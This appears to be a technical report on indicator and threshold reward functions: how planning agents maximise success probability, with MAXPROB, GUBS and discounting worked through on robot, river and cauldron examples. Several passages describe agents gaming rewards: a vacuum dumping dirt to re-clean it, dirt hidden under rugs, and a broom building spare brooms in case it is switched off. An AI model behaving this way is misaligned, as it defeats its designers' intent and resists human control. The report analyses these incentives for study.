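# Indicator and threshold reward functions and the incentives they create for planning agents

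## What indicator and threshold rewards are

In artificial intelligence and operations research, a reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens in the world, and an agent is anything that acts to get a high total of those numbers. One of the simplest reward functions is an indicator reward, which is 1 when a stated condition on the world holds and 0 otherwise. A threshold reward is given when some quantity, such as a score or a bank balance, reaches a fixed level, and it does not increase if the quantity rises further. Both are common in engineering and finance. In *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) give the examples of an aircraft that must reach its destination without a collision in uncertain weather and an investor who wants to reach a target level of wealth without first falling below a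 floor.

How an agent collects an indicator or threshold reward depends on details that a one-sentence description in plain English tends to leave out. A small example shows these details.

### A robot, three boxes and a bin

A robot stands beside a bin and a trolley that holds three boxes. Any box that lands in the bin stays there. The robot has three time steps, and at the start it must commit to either unloading the boxes one at a time or tipping the trolley. If it unloads, it lifts one box towards the bin at each step, and the box lands inside with probability 0.8. A miss leaves the box on the trolley and uses up the step. If it tips the trolley, all three boxes slide into the bin at the first step with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.3 they scatter across the floor, out of the robot's reach for the rest of the run.

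This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and transition probabilities, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state here records how many boxes are in the bin, which working method the robot chose and how many steps remain. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the textbook form of the reward function, which takes a state and an action and returns a number. When the outcome is random, that number is the average reward over the possible outcomes.

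A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For this robot only two policies matter, unloading and tipping. The return is the total reward collected over a run. Later rewards often count for less. Each step of delay then multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that comes two steps late counts for 0.81. Below, γ is 1, which means no discounting, unless the text gives another value.

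A planning agent predicts the consequences of different courses of action and picks one with the highest expected reward, which is the average reward weighted by probability. Suppose the reward is the number of boxes in the bin at the end. Unloading has an expected reward of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and tipping has an expected reward of 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so the agent unloads.

### Why an expected indicator is a probability

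Write G for the goal set, the set of states in which the reward pays, and 1[s ∈ G] for the function that equals 1 when the state s is in G and 0 otherwise. This function takes the value 1 with probability P(s ∈ G) and the value 0 the rest of the time, so its expected value is

E[1[s ∈ G]] = 1 × P(s ∈ G) + 0 × P(s ∉ G) = P(s ∈ G).

The lecture note *Indicator Function* states that the expected value of the indicator of any set of outcomes equals the probability of that set. An agent that maximises the expected value of an indicator is therefore maximising a probability, which explains much of its behaviour.

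A threshold reward is a kind of indicator reward. If X(s) is the quantity and c the level, the reward 1[X(s) ≥ c] is the indicator of the set of states where X is at least c, and its expected value is P(X ≥ c). The reward depends only on whether X reaches c. *Indicator Function* uses this identity to prove Markov's inequality, P(X ≥ c) ≤ E[X]/c for nonnegative X and positive c. The average of X therefore limits the probability of reaching c but doesn't determine it. Suppose c = 3, so the robot must get all the boxes into the bin. For unloading, the bound is 2.4/3 = 0.8, but the actual probability is 0.8³ = 0.512. For tipping, the bound is 2.1/3 = 0.7, which is also the actual probability. Tipping is therefore more likely to fill the bin, even though it gets fewer boxes in on average.

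A robot's reward for reaching a point in continuous space is usually a threshold reward on distance, though the threshold is easy to overlook. If the task is to put a box at one exact point on the floor, the probability of hitting that point is normally zero, and *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) notes that the agent will then almost surely never receive an indicator reward for an exact match. The usual fix, which *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts, is to give a reward of 1 when the distance to the target is below a small tolerance.

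The condition can also concern a whole run instead of a single state. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define an indicator for an event in the agent's full history. It is 1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not, and a fraction if the history leaves the matter uncertain. This indicator is technically a reward function. Its expected value generally depends on the policy, so the agent can shift the probability of the event. They call the event unriggable if no policy changes this expected value. A reward for a power cut at a distant station would be unriggable for the box robot, and would give it no reason to prefer one action over another. A reward for a full bin is offered because the robot can influence whether the bin gets filled, which makes the reward riggable.

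### Five forms that are easy to confuse

"The robot gets a point for having two boxes in the bin" can mean several things, and they lead to different choices even in this small example. Let N be the number of boxes in the bin after a step, T the last step, and G the set of states with N ≥ 2. An unloading robot has two boxes in the bin after two steps with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and at least two after three steps with probability 0.896.

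| Form of the rule | Formula | What its expected value measures | Unload | Tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on first arrival in G | 1[s is in G at some step up to T] | probability of ever reaching G | 0.896 | 0.7 |
| At every step in G | sum over steps t of 1[s at t is in G] | expected number of steps in G | 1.536 | 2.1 |
| One point per object | sum over boxes i of 1[box i in bin at T] | sum of the separate probabilities | 2.4 | 2.1 |
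| On the final total | 1[N at T ≥ 2] | probability of ending at or above the level | 0.896 | 0.7 |
| A level on the expected result | accept a policy if E[N at T] ≥ 2 | nothing: this is a test of policies | passes (2.4) | passes (2.1) |

By a goal, most people mean something that is rewarded once, when the agent first reaches it. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, implement this by ending the run as soon as the agent enters the goal set, so the return is either 0 or 1 and the expected return is the probability of success within the time limit. Similarly, a theorem in *A Value Function Space Approach for Hierarchical Planning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) shows that the best policy's value from any state equals the probability that it reaches a goal state.

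The theorem assumes γ = 1, and a lower γ can change which action a planning agent chooses. If a reward at the first step counts in full, then at γ = 0.9 unloading is worth 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.256 × 0.81 = 0.783, still more than the 0.7 for tipping. At γ = 0.7 unloading is worth only 0.573, so the agent tips. One way to keep interpreting these values as probabilities is to treat discounting as a constant chance that the task expires. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) bases its task language on a similar idea. Under this interpretation, 0.783 is the probability that an unloading robot gets two boxes in before a power cut that has a 10% chance of happening between any two consecutive steps.

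Rewarding the agent at every step in G reverses the choice even without discounting, because a successful tip fills the bin at once and then earns a point at all three steps. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) analyses a discounted version in which the agent can keep receiving reward after it reaches the goal set. The return then depends only on how many steps the agent takes to get there, so the agent maximises it by arriving as early as possible.

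Counting the steps on which something happens can give very different results from checking whether it ever happens, as an example from Littman and colleagues shows. An agent can take a bumpy route, which passes through a bad state for exactly one step and then reaches the goal, or a slippery route, which reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p but otherwise traps the agent in a bad state forever. The designer wants the highest probability of reaching the goal without touching a bad state. That probability is 0 on the bumpy route, so the slippery route is right for every p below 1. Suppose the designer tries to express this with a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, and a discount factor of γ = 0.8. The bumpy route has a penalty of r. Being trapped has a total penalty of r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ...) = 5r, so the slippery route has an expected penalty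 of 5pr. With p = 0.1, that is 0.5r, and any r above 0.16 produces the right choice. With p = 0.3, it is 1.5r, and no penalty produces the right choice because raising r only makes the bumpy route look better by comparison.

The penalty applies to every visit, but the designer cared only whether the agent visited a bad state at all. Littman and colleagues fix this by adding memory to the state that records whether the agent has already visited one, so that the penalty applies only to the first visit. A reward for first arrival needs the same memory if the run continues afterwards.

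With one point per object, the expected return is the sum of the boxes' separate probabilities of being in the bin, even when the boxes succeed or fail together, as they do on a tipped trolley. When the reward depends on the final total reaching a threshold, it also matters whether the risk is spread across the boxes or concentrated. With a threshold of two boxes, unloading is better because it reaches the threshold with probability 0.896, compared with 0.7 for tipping. Raising only the threshold to three makes tipping better, because its probability stays at 0.7 while the probability for unloading falls to 0.512.

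*Thresholded Rewards* (McMillen and Veloso, 2007) is the standard treatment of a threshold on the final total, and its motivating example is robot football. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps and adds up intermediate rewards, which in football gives the goal difference. At the end, a threshold function converts the sum into the reward that counts: 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. This reward can also be written with indicators, as the indicator of a win minus the indicator of a loss, so its expected value is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing.

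Because the payment depends on the accumulated score, an agent can no longer plan using only the position on the field. McMillen and Veloso build a larger MDP whose states also include the steps remaining and the score so far. Its reward is zero except in states with no steps remaining, and ordinary planning methods can solve it.

In the table, the threshold on the final total and the reward on first arrival have the same values only because boxes never leave the bin. If a worker could take a box out, a robot that had already got two boxes into the bin would keep its first-arrival reward but might fail the final count.

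The last row of the table differs from the others because it applies the level to the expected result, 1[E[N] ≥ 2], so any policy that meets the level will do. Agents that follow this rule are satisficers, which belong with the methods for limiting how hard an agent tries. An agent with a threshold reward instead looks for the policy that maximizes E[1[N ≥ 2]], where the level is inside the expectation. Both of the robot's policies meet the level in expectation, so a satisficer might choose either, but an agent with a threshold reward at the same level has a reason to unload.

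### What "incentive" means

A reward encourages an action open to the agent if the highest expected return the agent can attain by taking the action, and then acting as well as possible, is greater than the highest it can attain otherwise. It discourages the action if the first return is lower, and does neither if the two are equal.

The box robot could also spend a step wiping its gripper before it unloads, which would raise its probability of placing a box to 0.95. Two steps would remain, so to reach a threshold of two boxes the robot would need to succeed on both attempts, which happens with probability 0.95² = 0.9025. Without wiping, the probability of reaching the threshold is 0.896, so the threshold reward encourages wiping, although its formula contains no term for the gripper. A reward of one point per box discourages wiping, because wiping lowers the best attainable return from 2.4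 to 1.9. If wiping raised the probability of placing a box only to 0.9, the threshold reward would discourage it too, because the probability of reaching the threshold would fall to 0.81.

This report measures incentives as *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does, using the maximum expected utility attainable over all policies. For instance, an observation matters to a decision if this maximum falls when the agent has to do without it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains that such an analysis lets an outsider predict an agent's behaviour, imperfectly, from its goal and environment, without knowing how the agent works inside. The analysis assumes that the agent is capable enough to do what helps it, since a clumsy agent can have an incentive and never act on it.

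Incentives can be defined broadly or narrowly. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) says an agent has an "intervention incentive" on a variable whenever free control of that variable would raise the best value the agent could attain. Carey and colleagues object that, under this definition, a chess program would always have an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring one about. A narrower definition that counts only actions the agent can actually take is more useful for predicting behaviour.

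### Planners and learners

These calculations all assumed that the robot knows the probabilities and the reward formula. A planner with that knowledge can calculate the two policies' expected rewards, 0.896 and 0.7, before it touches a box. A learner has to estimate them by acting and adjusting to the rewards it receives, which may come with no explanation of what earned them. Under the two-box threshold, for example, a run returns 0 whether it ends with one box in the bin or with boxes all over the floor. The robot would need about thirty runs of each policy before the expected difference between their average rewards reached two standard errors. This is an easy case because both policies succeed most of the time. When success is rare, learning can stall altogether.

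Many systems learn a model of the world from experience and then plan with it. A planner and a learner have the same incentives, because incentives depend on the reward and the world, not on what the agent has learned so far. They differ in how soon, if ever, they act on those incentives.

### Why designers choose these rewards

Graded rewards are hard to write. Littman and colleagues observe that reward functions work best when every action and outcome can be converted into a single unit, such as time, money or energy, and that it is difficult to assign a meaningful value to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. An indicator reward spares the designer from assigning these values, but in effect it sets the value of everything outside the stated condition to zero, which the designer might not have chosen on reflection.

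Indicators are also easy to check. Florensa and colleagues argue that in many real tasks it is hard to tell whether an agent is getting closer to the goal but easy to tell when it has arrived, and they give a maze as an example. A designer could work out a measure of progress by hand for each new task, but a test for success is often already available. Each expected return is also a success rate, so Florensa and colleagues can average over many goals to get the probability that the agent reaches a goal drawn at random.

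MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes the impression that such rewards are safe because they are narrow. Its example is the task of filling a cauldron, with the obvious utility function: 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty. This function seems to concern only one cauldron, whereas an order never to let a human being come to harm would bear on the whole world. The talk disputes that the function is so narrow, partly because the probability of a full cauldron can always go a little higher.

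## Reward for reaching a goal: maximising the probability of success

An agent rewarded for a full cauldron will keep working as long as more work makes a full cauldron more likely, unless the reward also penalises the work. This is true even though filling a cauldron looks like a small job with a natural end.

### The cauldron argument

The example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps pouring until the water overflows. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google by Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, gives a fuller version of the argument. Soares imagines that Mickey programs the broom to predict the expected score of each available action and pick one that scores high. One problem is that Mickey's score leaves out nearly everything else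 he cares about, such as a dry workshop, and the other concerns probability.

Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron and is 99.9% confident that it counts as full. There might be a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Stopping now has an expected reward of 0.999. If pouring one more pail would raise that to 0.9991, the broom pours, because the reward includes no penalty for using water, time or effort. It then faces the same choice again. Shrinking the reward wouldn't help, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the options.

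Soares stresses that this reward is bounded, so the broom can never earn more than 1. A broom that earned a point per pail would overfill the cauldron, but this broom's effort is open-ended only because it maximises expected reward. Mickey presumably wanted a full cauldron for a reasonable amount of effort, but the reward depends only on whether the cauldron is full.

In an earlier talk for MIRI, Yudkowsky says that an agent with galactic-scale technology might dump enormous volumes of water on the cauldron for a minute increase in the probability that it is full. The broom might also build more brooms in case something happens to the first one, such as Mickey switching it off. It would not need a drive to reproduce, because a spare broom makes a full cauldron slightly more likely. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent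 that is uncertain whether it has already succeeded. Its only goal is to make ten paperclips, and once it has apparently made them, it always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping.

### Planning for success alone

Researchers in automated planning have also studied how to maximise the probability of reaching a goal. Their standard model is the stochastic shortest path problem, in which every action has a cost and the agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching a goal. The model assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012), object that this assumption rules out many real problems, such as sending a rover to Mars or steering a robot through a building with staircases. If every policy might leave the agent in a dead end, where costs accumulate forever,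 then every policy has an infinite expected cost and the model can't rank them.

One way out is to ignore costs and maximise the probability of reaching the goal, an objective known as MAXPROB. Let P*(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the goal set G from state s. Then

P*(s) = 1 if s is in G,

P*(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) P*(s′) otherwise,

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. A dead end is a state with P*(s) = 0. If the box robot from the earlier example needs all three boxes in the bin, a scattered trolley is a dead end. So is a single miss while unloading, because the two remaining steps are too few for three boxes. A MAXPROB agent treats these two failures as equally bad, although only one of them leaves boxes all over the floor.

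MAXPROB also gives the agent no reason to hurry. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example in which the best attainable probability of success is 0.95 and one action leaves the agent where it is. Waiting for a step and then acting optimally still succeeds with probability 0.95, so waiting ties with acting at every step. An agent that always breaks the tie by waiting never reaches the goal. The equation for P* can't rule this out, which is one reason planners reintroduce costs.

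### Probability first, cost second

Both of these 2012 papers rank policies first by their probability of success and bring costs back only to break ties. Kolobov and colleagues motivate this with an ascent of Mount Everest, where climbers may regard death as infinitely costly. Such climbers would want the plan with the best chance of reaching the top alive, and among equally safe plans they would choose the one with the lowest cost.

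In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, two policies succeed with probability 0.95 and a third with probability 0.05. One of the third policy's actions has a negative cost, which brings its expected cost down to −0.9, so an agent that minimised expected cost would choose it. The probability-first rule eliminates that policy, then compares the other two by the average cost of their successful runs, which is 1.05 for one and 2.05 for the other.

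That average leaves out money spent on runs that fail. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes another version of the rule that also counts the cost of a failed run up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. This can change which policy is preferred. Suppose two policies both succeed with probability 0.95. One costs 1 when it succeeds and 1,000 when it fails, and the other costs 2 either way. The first policy is preferred if only successful runs count. If failed runs count too, its expected cost is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.95, so the second policy is preferred.

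Cost cannot outweigh the probability of success in either version. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves in Theorem 1 that for any amount L, however large, and any δ above zero, however small, there is a planning problem with two policies where the rule prefers the first, even though its probability of success is higher by less than δ and its expected cost is higher by more than L. The proof uses a single decision in which the rule selects action a over action b. Action a reaches the goal for certain at a cost above L + 1. Action b costs 1 and reaches the goal with a probability between 1 − δ and 1, and otherwise leads to a dead end.

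In their example, a person wants to cross a river that flows towards a waterfall. The person can walk upstream for up to 9,999 metres and then swim, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge that is completely safe. Each stroke carries the swimmer one position across with probability 0.8 and one position downstream with probability 0.2, so a longer walk makes the swim safer. Under the probability-first rule, the person always walks to the bridge.

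The last few thousand metres of that walk barely reduce the risk of drowning. Suppose the river is three strokes wide and the swimmer enters it twenty positions above the waterfall. The swimmer drowns only if twenty strokes fail before three succeed, which has a probability of about 1.6 in a trillion. Under the rule, the person would still walk thousands of metres further to remove that risk.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) gives the example of a traveller deciding at 11 in the morning when to leave for an airport that they must reach by 11 at night. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999 and leaving in two hours with probability 0.998, so a probability-first planner leaves now. Crispino (2023), in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta*, notes that such a planner would also pay any taxi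 fare if the taxi were even slightly more likely than the bus to arrive on time.

Theorem 1 proves only that such problems exist, and many problems are not like this. But it does show that using cost as a tie-breaker doesn't answer the cauldron argument. The broom with a 99.9% chance of success isn't facing a tie, so it would still pour the next pail under this rule.

### Putting a price on success

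Cost limits an agent's effort only if the agent can trade it against the probability of success. Kolobov and colleagues allow this trade-off by setting a finite penalty D for failure. In their example, someone has forgotten about a concert until the day itself and could hire a business jet or take a cheaper flight with a risky connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheaper flight is the sensible choice. The agent may also give up and accept the penalty D whenever the expected cost of carrying on is at least that high.

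With a penalty, the designer has to choose a large enough D. Kolobov and colleagues prove that every D above some level gives the same choices as the probability-first rule, but the level depends on the problem. Below that level, the probability of success can drop sharply. In their example, one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and another costs 3 and always succeeds. At D = 4, the first has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the agent is indifferent between the two. In practice, a large enough D may be easy to guess. A penalty of 500 produced probability-first behaviour on all 21 of their benchmark problems, which suggests that those benchmarks contained no extreme trade-offs like the one in Theorem 1.

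Freire and Delgado's alternative is a utility function called GUBS, short for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics. A run with total cost C has utility

U = u(C) + K × 1[the run reaches the goal].

Here u falls as the cost rises but stays between a minimum and a maximum, and K is a constant bonus for success. If K is larger than the difference between the maximum and minimum of u, every successful run is better than every failed run, regardless of their costs. But a policy with a slightly lower probability of success can still be better than another policy if it reduces the cost enough.

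In one example, an agent chooses between a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 and one that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. Its utility includes a term u, which falls from 1 at no cost to 0 at unlimited cost, and success adds K. In the best case for the 0.89 policy, u is 1 in its successful runs, 0 in its failed runs, and 0 in every run of the 0.90 policy. The expected utilities are then 0.89 × (1 + K) for the 0.89 policy and 0.90 × K for the 0.90 policy, which are equal when K = 89. If K is above 89, the 0.90 policy has the higher expected utility whatever the two policies cost.

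Below 89 the answer depends on how quickly u falls. Freire and Delgado use an exponential, u(C) = e^(−λC), in their experiments. If failed runs keep accumulating costs, so that their u is 0, the turning points are:

| Cost utility | u(1) | u(1,000) | K at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case for the cheap policy | 1 | 0 | 89 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.000 | 80.5 |
| λ = 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.368 | 55.8 |

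A penalty for failure has no such ceiling. If each policy incurs its full cost whether or not it succeeds, the choice changes at D = (1,000 − 1)/0.01 = 99,900, and multiplying both costs by ten multiplies that figure by ten. With GUBS, the designer can choose K before knowing the costs. More generally, Freire and Delgado prove that when the range of u is 1, a GUBS agent can prefer a less reliable policy only if that policy's success probability is more than K/(K + 1) times that of the more reliable one. With K = 1 this factor is one half, so if some policy is certain to succeed, the agent never chooses one with less than a 50% chance of success.

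That is only the worst case. In Freire and Delgado's experiment, the river is a grid 5 cells wide and 100 long, and the agent starts close to the waterfall. Every move costs 1, and the route over the bridge costs 201 and always succeeds. They tested three currents, which sweep a swimmer downstream with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 at each move. A probability-first planner takes the bridge in all three. With λ = 0.1 and K = 1, the GUBS planner reached the goal with probability above 0.96 in each current. Freire and Delgado also varied K from 0 to 30, and report that the bridge became the best route only in the strongest current. In the two weaker currents, swimming was already almost certain to succeed.

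The formula explains why the planner accepted some risk. At a cost of 201, u is about two billionths, so at K = 1 the bridge is worth almost exactly 1. A route that costs 30 when it succeeds has u = 0.05 and is worth 1.05 times its probability of success, so it beats the bridge if that probability is above about 0.953. In the strongest current, however, GUBS with λ = 0.1 had a lower probability of success at a given average cost than either a penalty or discounting. Freire and Delgado attribute this to the attitude to risk built into the exponential u. Smaller values of λ narrowed the gap.

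A GUBS agent also gives less weight to further costs the more cost it has already incurred. With λ = 0.1, a past cost of 30 multiplies the utility of all further savings by e^(−3), or about 0.05. In the choice between 0.90 and 0.89, this lowers the turning point from K = 80.5 to K = 4. An agent with K = 10 would therefore choose the lower-cost policy at the start but the higher-cost one after incurring a cost of 30. If its costs keep rising, it ends up behaving like a probability-first planner. Its best action thus depends on its accumulated cost as well as its position, which *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* treats as a practical drawback of the method. This also makes GUBS a weaker remedy in the cauldron example, because the broom has less reason to save water the more it has already poured.

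### Discounting trades certainty for speed

Many designers discount the goal reward instead of specifying a cost, usually to make the agent finish sooner. The agent then no longer maximises the probability of success alone. If one policy succeeds with probability p after m steps and another with probability q after n steps, the agent compares p × γ^m with q × γ^n, where γ is the discount factor.

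| Discount factor γ | 95% success in 10 steps | 100% success in 30 steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.859 | 0.740 | fast |
| 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.970 | certain |

The switch happens at γ ≈ 0.9974, where γ^20 = 0.95. Discounting acts like the random power cut in the box example, as Chatterjee and colleagues also show for their model. At γ = 0.99, the cut comes after about 100 steps on average, so taking 20 extra steps adds a serious risk of a cut before the agent reaches the goal.

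A discount factor that is safe for one problem can be wrong for another. If the certain policy took 2,010 steps instead of 30, the agent would prefer it only if γ were above about 0.99997, and an agent with γ = 0.999 would choose the fast policy by a wide margin. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves more generally that no discounted reward chosen without knowledge of the transition probabilities can replace the goal of eventually reaching a state. The proof uses transition probabilities so small that the goal takes a very long time to reach, even though the best policy still reaches it with probability 1.

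For a single problem with a time limit and finitely many policies, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* that for every γ close enough to 1, the best policy maximises the probability of success and, among policies that do, takes the fewest steps on average when it succeeds. They approximate the value of a policy that succeeds with probability p, taking L steps on average when it does, as roughly p × (1 − ε(L − 1)), where ε = 1 − γ. As ε shrinks, the effect of length becomes too small to outweigh any fixed difference in p, so length only matters between policies that are equally likely to succeed.

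Ayoub and colleagues tested this on language models that earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer to a maths problem. They discounted the reward for each token, or piece of text, that a model used in reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, discounting shortened Qwen2.5 7B's average answer from 218 tokens to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Llama 3 8B's average answer shrank from 125 tokens to 109, and its accuracy was 80.9% before and 81.1% after. Accuracy held steady partly because they kept only discount factors that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. In a separate test with a smaller model, heavier discounting made answers shorter but could also reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts. Without discounting, the models had no incentive to cut tokens that did not measurably improve their accuracy.

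When the task is to keep returning to a state, raising γ doesn't always make the agent maximise its probability of success. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) gives an example with two actions. The first always leads to a cycle that earns a reward at every second step. The second leads to a reward at every step with probability α, and otherwise to a dead end. As γ approaches 1, the agent prefers the second action whenever α is above one half, even though the first is certain to succeed. The remedy is to discount once per rewarded visit and ignore the steps in between. *DeepLTL* (2024) applies this to a similar choice between a certain success and a 99% chance, and the agent then chooses the certain one.

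Discounting does not put a general limit on effort, because it penalises only delay. A broom with a discounted reward has a reason to fill the cauldron quickly, and to build fifty brooms if they can fill it sooner than one.

### When the effort ends

The weakest step in the cauldron argument is the claim that the probability can always go higher. Yudkowsky's reason is that real probabilities never quite reach 1, which is sensible for an agent reasoning about the physical world but doesn't show that the agent can always raise them. A broom with a 0.1% doubt will keep working only if some available action would reduce that doubt. Another pail won't help if the doubt is about a meteorite landing on the workshop in the next second, and it could lower the probability of success if it might crack the cauldron. A broom that can only carry water will soon run out of actions that help. One that can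 also buy sensors, reinforce the walls and build other brooms will take much longer, so the argument is stronger for more capable agents.

Some models do allow a success probability of exactly 1, as with the bridge over the river. Once the agent reaches that probability, no further action can improve it, so even a tiny penalty for acting makes the agent stop. Without a penalty, the agent is indifferent between stopping and continuing. Rounding can have the same effect by accident, because a planner that stores probabilities to three decimal places treats 0.99991 and 0.99992 as equal. In *Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet study deliberate versions, in which the planner only has to reach a given probability of success or find the maximum to a given accuracy.

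The broom's incentives also depend on the form of the reward. If the run ends as soon as the cauldron is actually full, later leaks don't matter and the broom has nothing left to gain. If the reward instead depends on whether the cauldron is full at midnight, the broom has a reason to guard against leaks until then.

Limited resources restrict how much effort an agent can make, but give it no reason to make less than it can. A broom with ten spare pails of water will use all ten if each one helps, and would benefit from finding an eleventh. Scarcity can discourage a particular precaution without reducing the agent's overall effort. For example, the box robot skips wiping its gripper when using that time step to lift a box would increase the probability of success more.

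If the reward includes a penalty for work, the agent stops when the penalty for the next unit of work exceeds what that unit adds to the expected reward. How soon it stops depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose again that the chance of failure is 0.1% and the reward for success is 1. If each extra pail halves the remaining chance of failure, the broom pours three more pails at a penalty of 0.0001 per pail, nine at a millionth and sixteen at a hundred-millionth. If the gains shrink more slowly, so that the chance of failure after n extra pails is 0.001/(n + 1), the broom pours 2, 31 and 315 extra pails at the same penalties. A designer who wants to limit the broom's effort therefore needs a fair idea of how much later pails would help, and also has to penalise the use of everything else the broom could use instead of water.

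## Rewards that count: repeated events and cases near a pass mark

The broom could earn its reward only once, for filling one cauldron. Many rewards are totals, such as a point for each time step on which a floor is clean, for each load of dirt collected or for each pupil who passes an exam. Each item in the total is still an indicator, but an agent that maximises the total is no longer maximising the probability of any single event. It may have a reason to undo its work and repeat it, or to give up on the cases that need the most help.

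### What a running total measures

Suppose the reward is 1 at every step on which the world is in the goal set G. As with the sum over boxes, the separate probabilities add up, so with discounting the expected return is

E[Σ γ^t 1[s_t ∈ G]] = Σ γ^t P(s_t ∈ G),

where s_t is the state at step t and the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is the expected discounted time in G. Multiplying it by 1 − γ turns it into a probability. If a power cut ends the run with probability 1 − γ after each step, it is the probability that the world is in G when the cut comes. So the agent tries to be in G at a random moment, which isn't the same as trying to get there at some point.

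Without discounting, the expected number of visits to G equals the probability of at least one visit multiplied by the average number of visits in runs that reach G. A plan that is certain to visit G exactly once has an expected count of 1. A plan that visits G a hundred times with probability 0.02, and otherwise never, has an expected count of 2. A reward per visit therefore favours the second plan, although it misses G in 98% of runs.

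Summing reward over objects has a similar effect. If the box robot earns a point for each box in the bin, raising one box's probability of being there from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9. The reward is the same whether a box holds broken glass or paper. When some boxes take more work than others, the agent therefore starts with the easiest. If the robot has ten minutes, and ten boxes of paper take one minute each while a heavy box of glass takes two, it bins the paper and leaves the glass. The designer can give the glass a larger weight, but must then decide how many boxes of paper it is worth.

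### Paying for events and paying for states

The standard example of a badly chosen count is a vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) warn that if the measure of success is the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition of the same textbook, the agent cleans the floor, dumps everything it has collected, and cleans the floor again, so it doesn't need new dirt.

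Both versions reward an event, the removal of dirt, when the designer wanted a state, a clean floor. The chapter instead proposes awarding a point for each clean square at each time step. Its simplest world has two squares, A and B, and lasts for 1,000 steps. Suppose both squares start dirty, the agent starts on A, and moving, cleaning and dumping dirt each take one step. One agent cleans A, moves to B, cleans it and stops. Another stays on A and alternates between cleaning and dumping.

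| Reward | Honest agent | Dumping agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 each time the agent cleans a dirty square | 2 | 500 |
| 1 per clean square after each step | 1,998 | 500 |

Under the event reward, the dumping agent earns 500 points and the other agent earns 2. The dumping agent still comes out ahead at any discount factor above zero, because both agents earn a point at the first and third steps and only the dumping agent earns any after that.

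The loop exists because the agent earns a point for cleaning a square and loses nothing for dirtying it again. Lecture slides from the University of Washington suggest a large penalty for dumping dirt, but in this example one point is enough. A cycle of dumping and cleaning then earns nothing overall, and with discounting it makes a small loss, because the penalty comes before the reward. But the agent could still dirty squares without dumping, by knocking over a plant pot or opening the door on a windy day. To remove the incentive for that too, the designer would have to subtract a point whenever a clean square becomes dirty, whatever the cause. The undiscounted total would then equal the number of clean squares at the end minus the number at the start, so the event reward would have become a reward for the final state.

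Designers still have a practical reason to count events because, as Russell and Norvig note, it is harder to determine how clean the floor is than to weigh the dirt. Using a simple measurement of the state can cause other problems. In a small simulation in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), an agent rewarded for squares that looked clean covered dirt with rugs and never delivered any to the bin.

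A reward for each step spent in a state also leaves the agent indifferent between some behaviors. An honest vacuum cleaner that has finished can shuttle between the squares for the rest of the run without losing any reward, so *Intelligent Agents* considers a penalty of one point per move. In the example above, the agent that stops would then score 1,997 and the agent that shuttles would score 1,000. The total also doesn't depend on how the clean time is spread out. *Intelligent Agents* notes that an agent that does a mediocre job all the time can achieve the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks. With no discounting, keeping half of the floor clean all day earns the same total as keeping the whole floor clean for half the day.

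### Paying once

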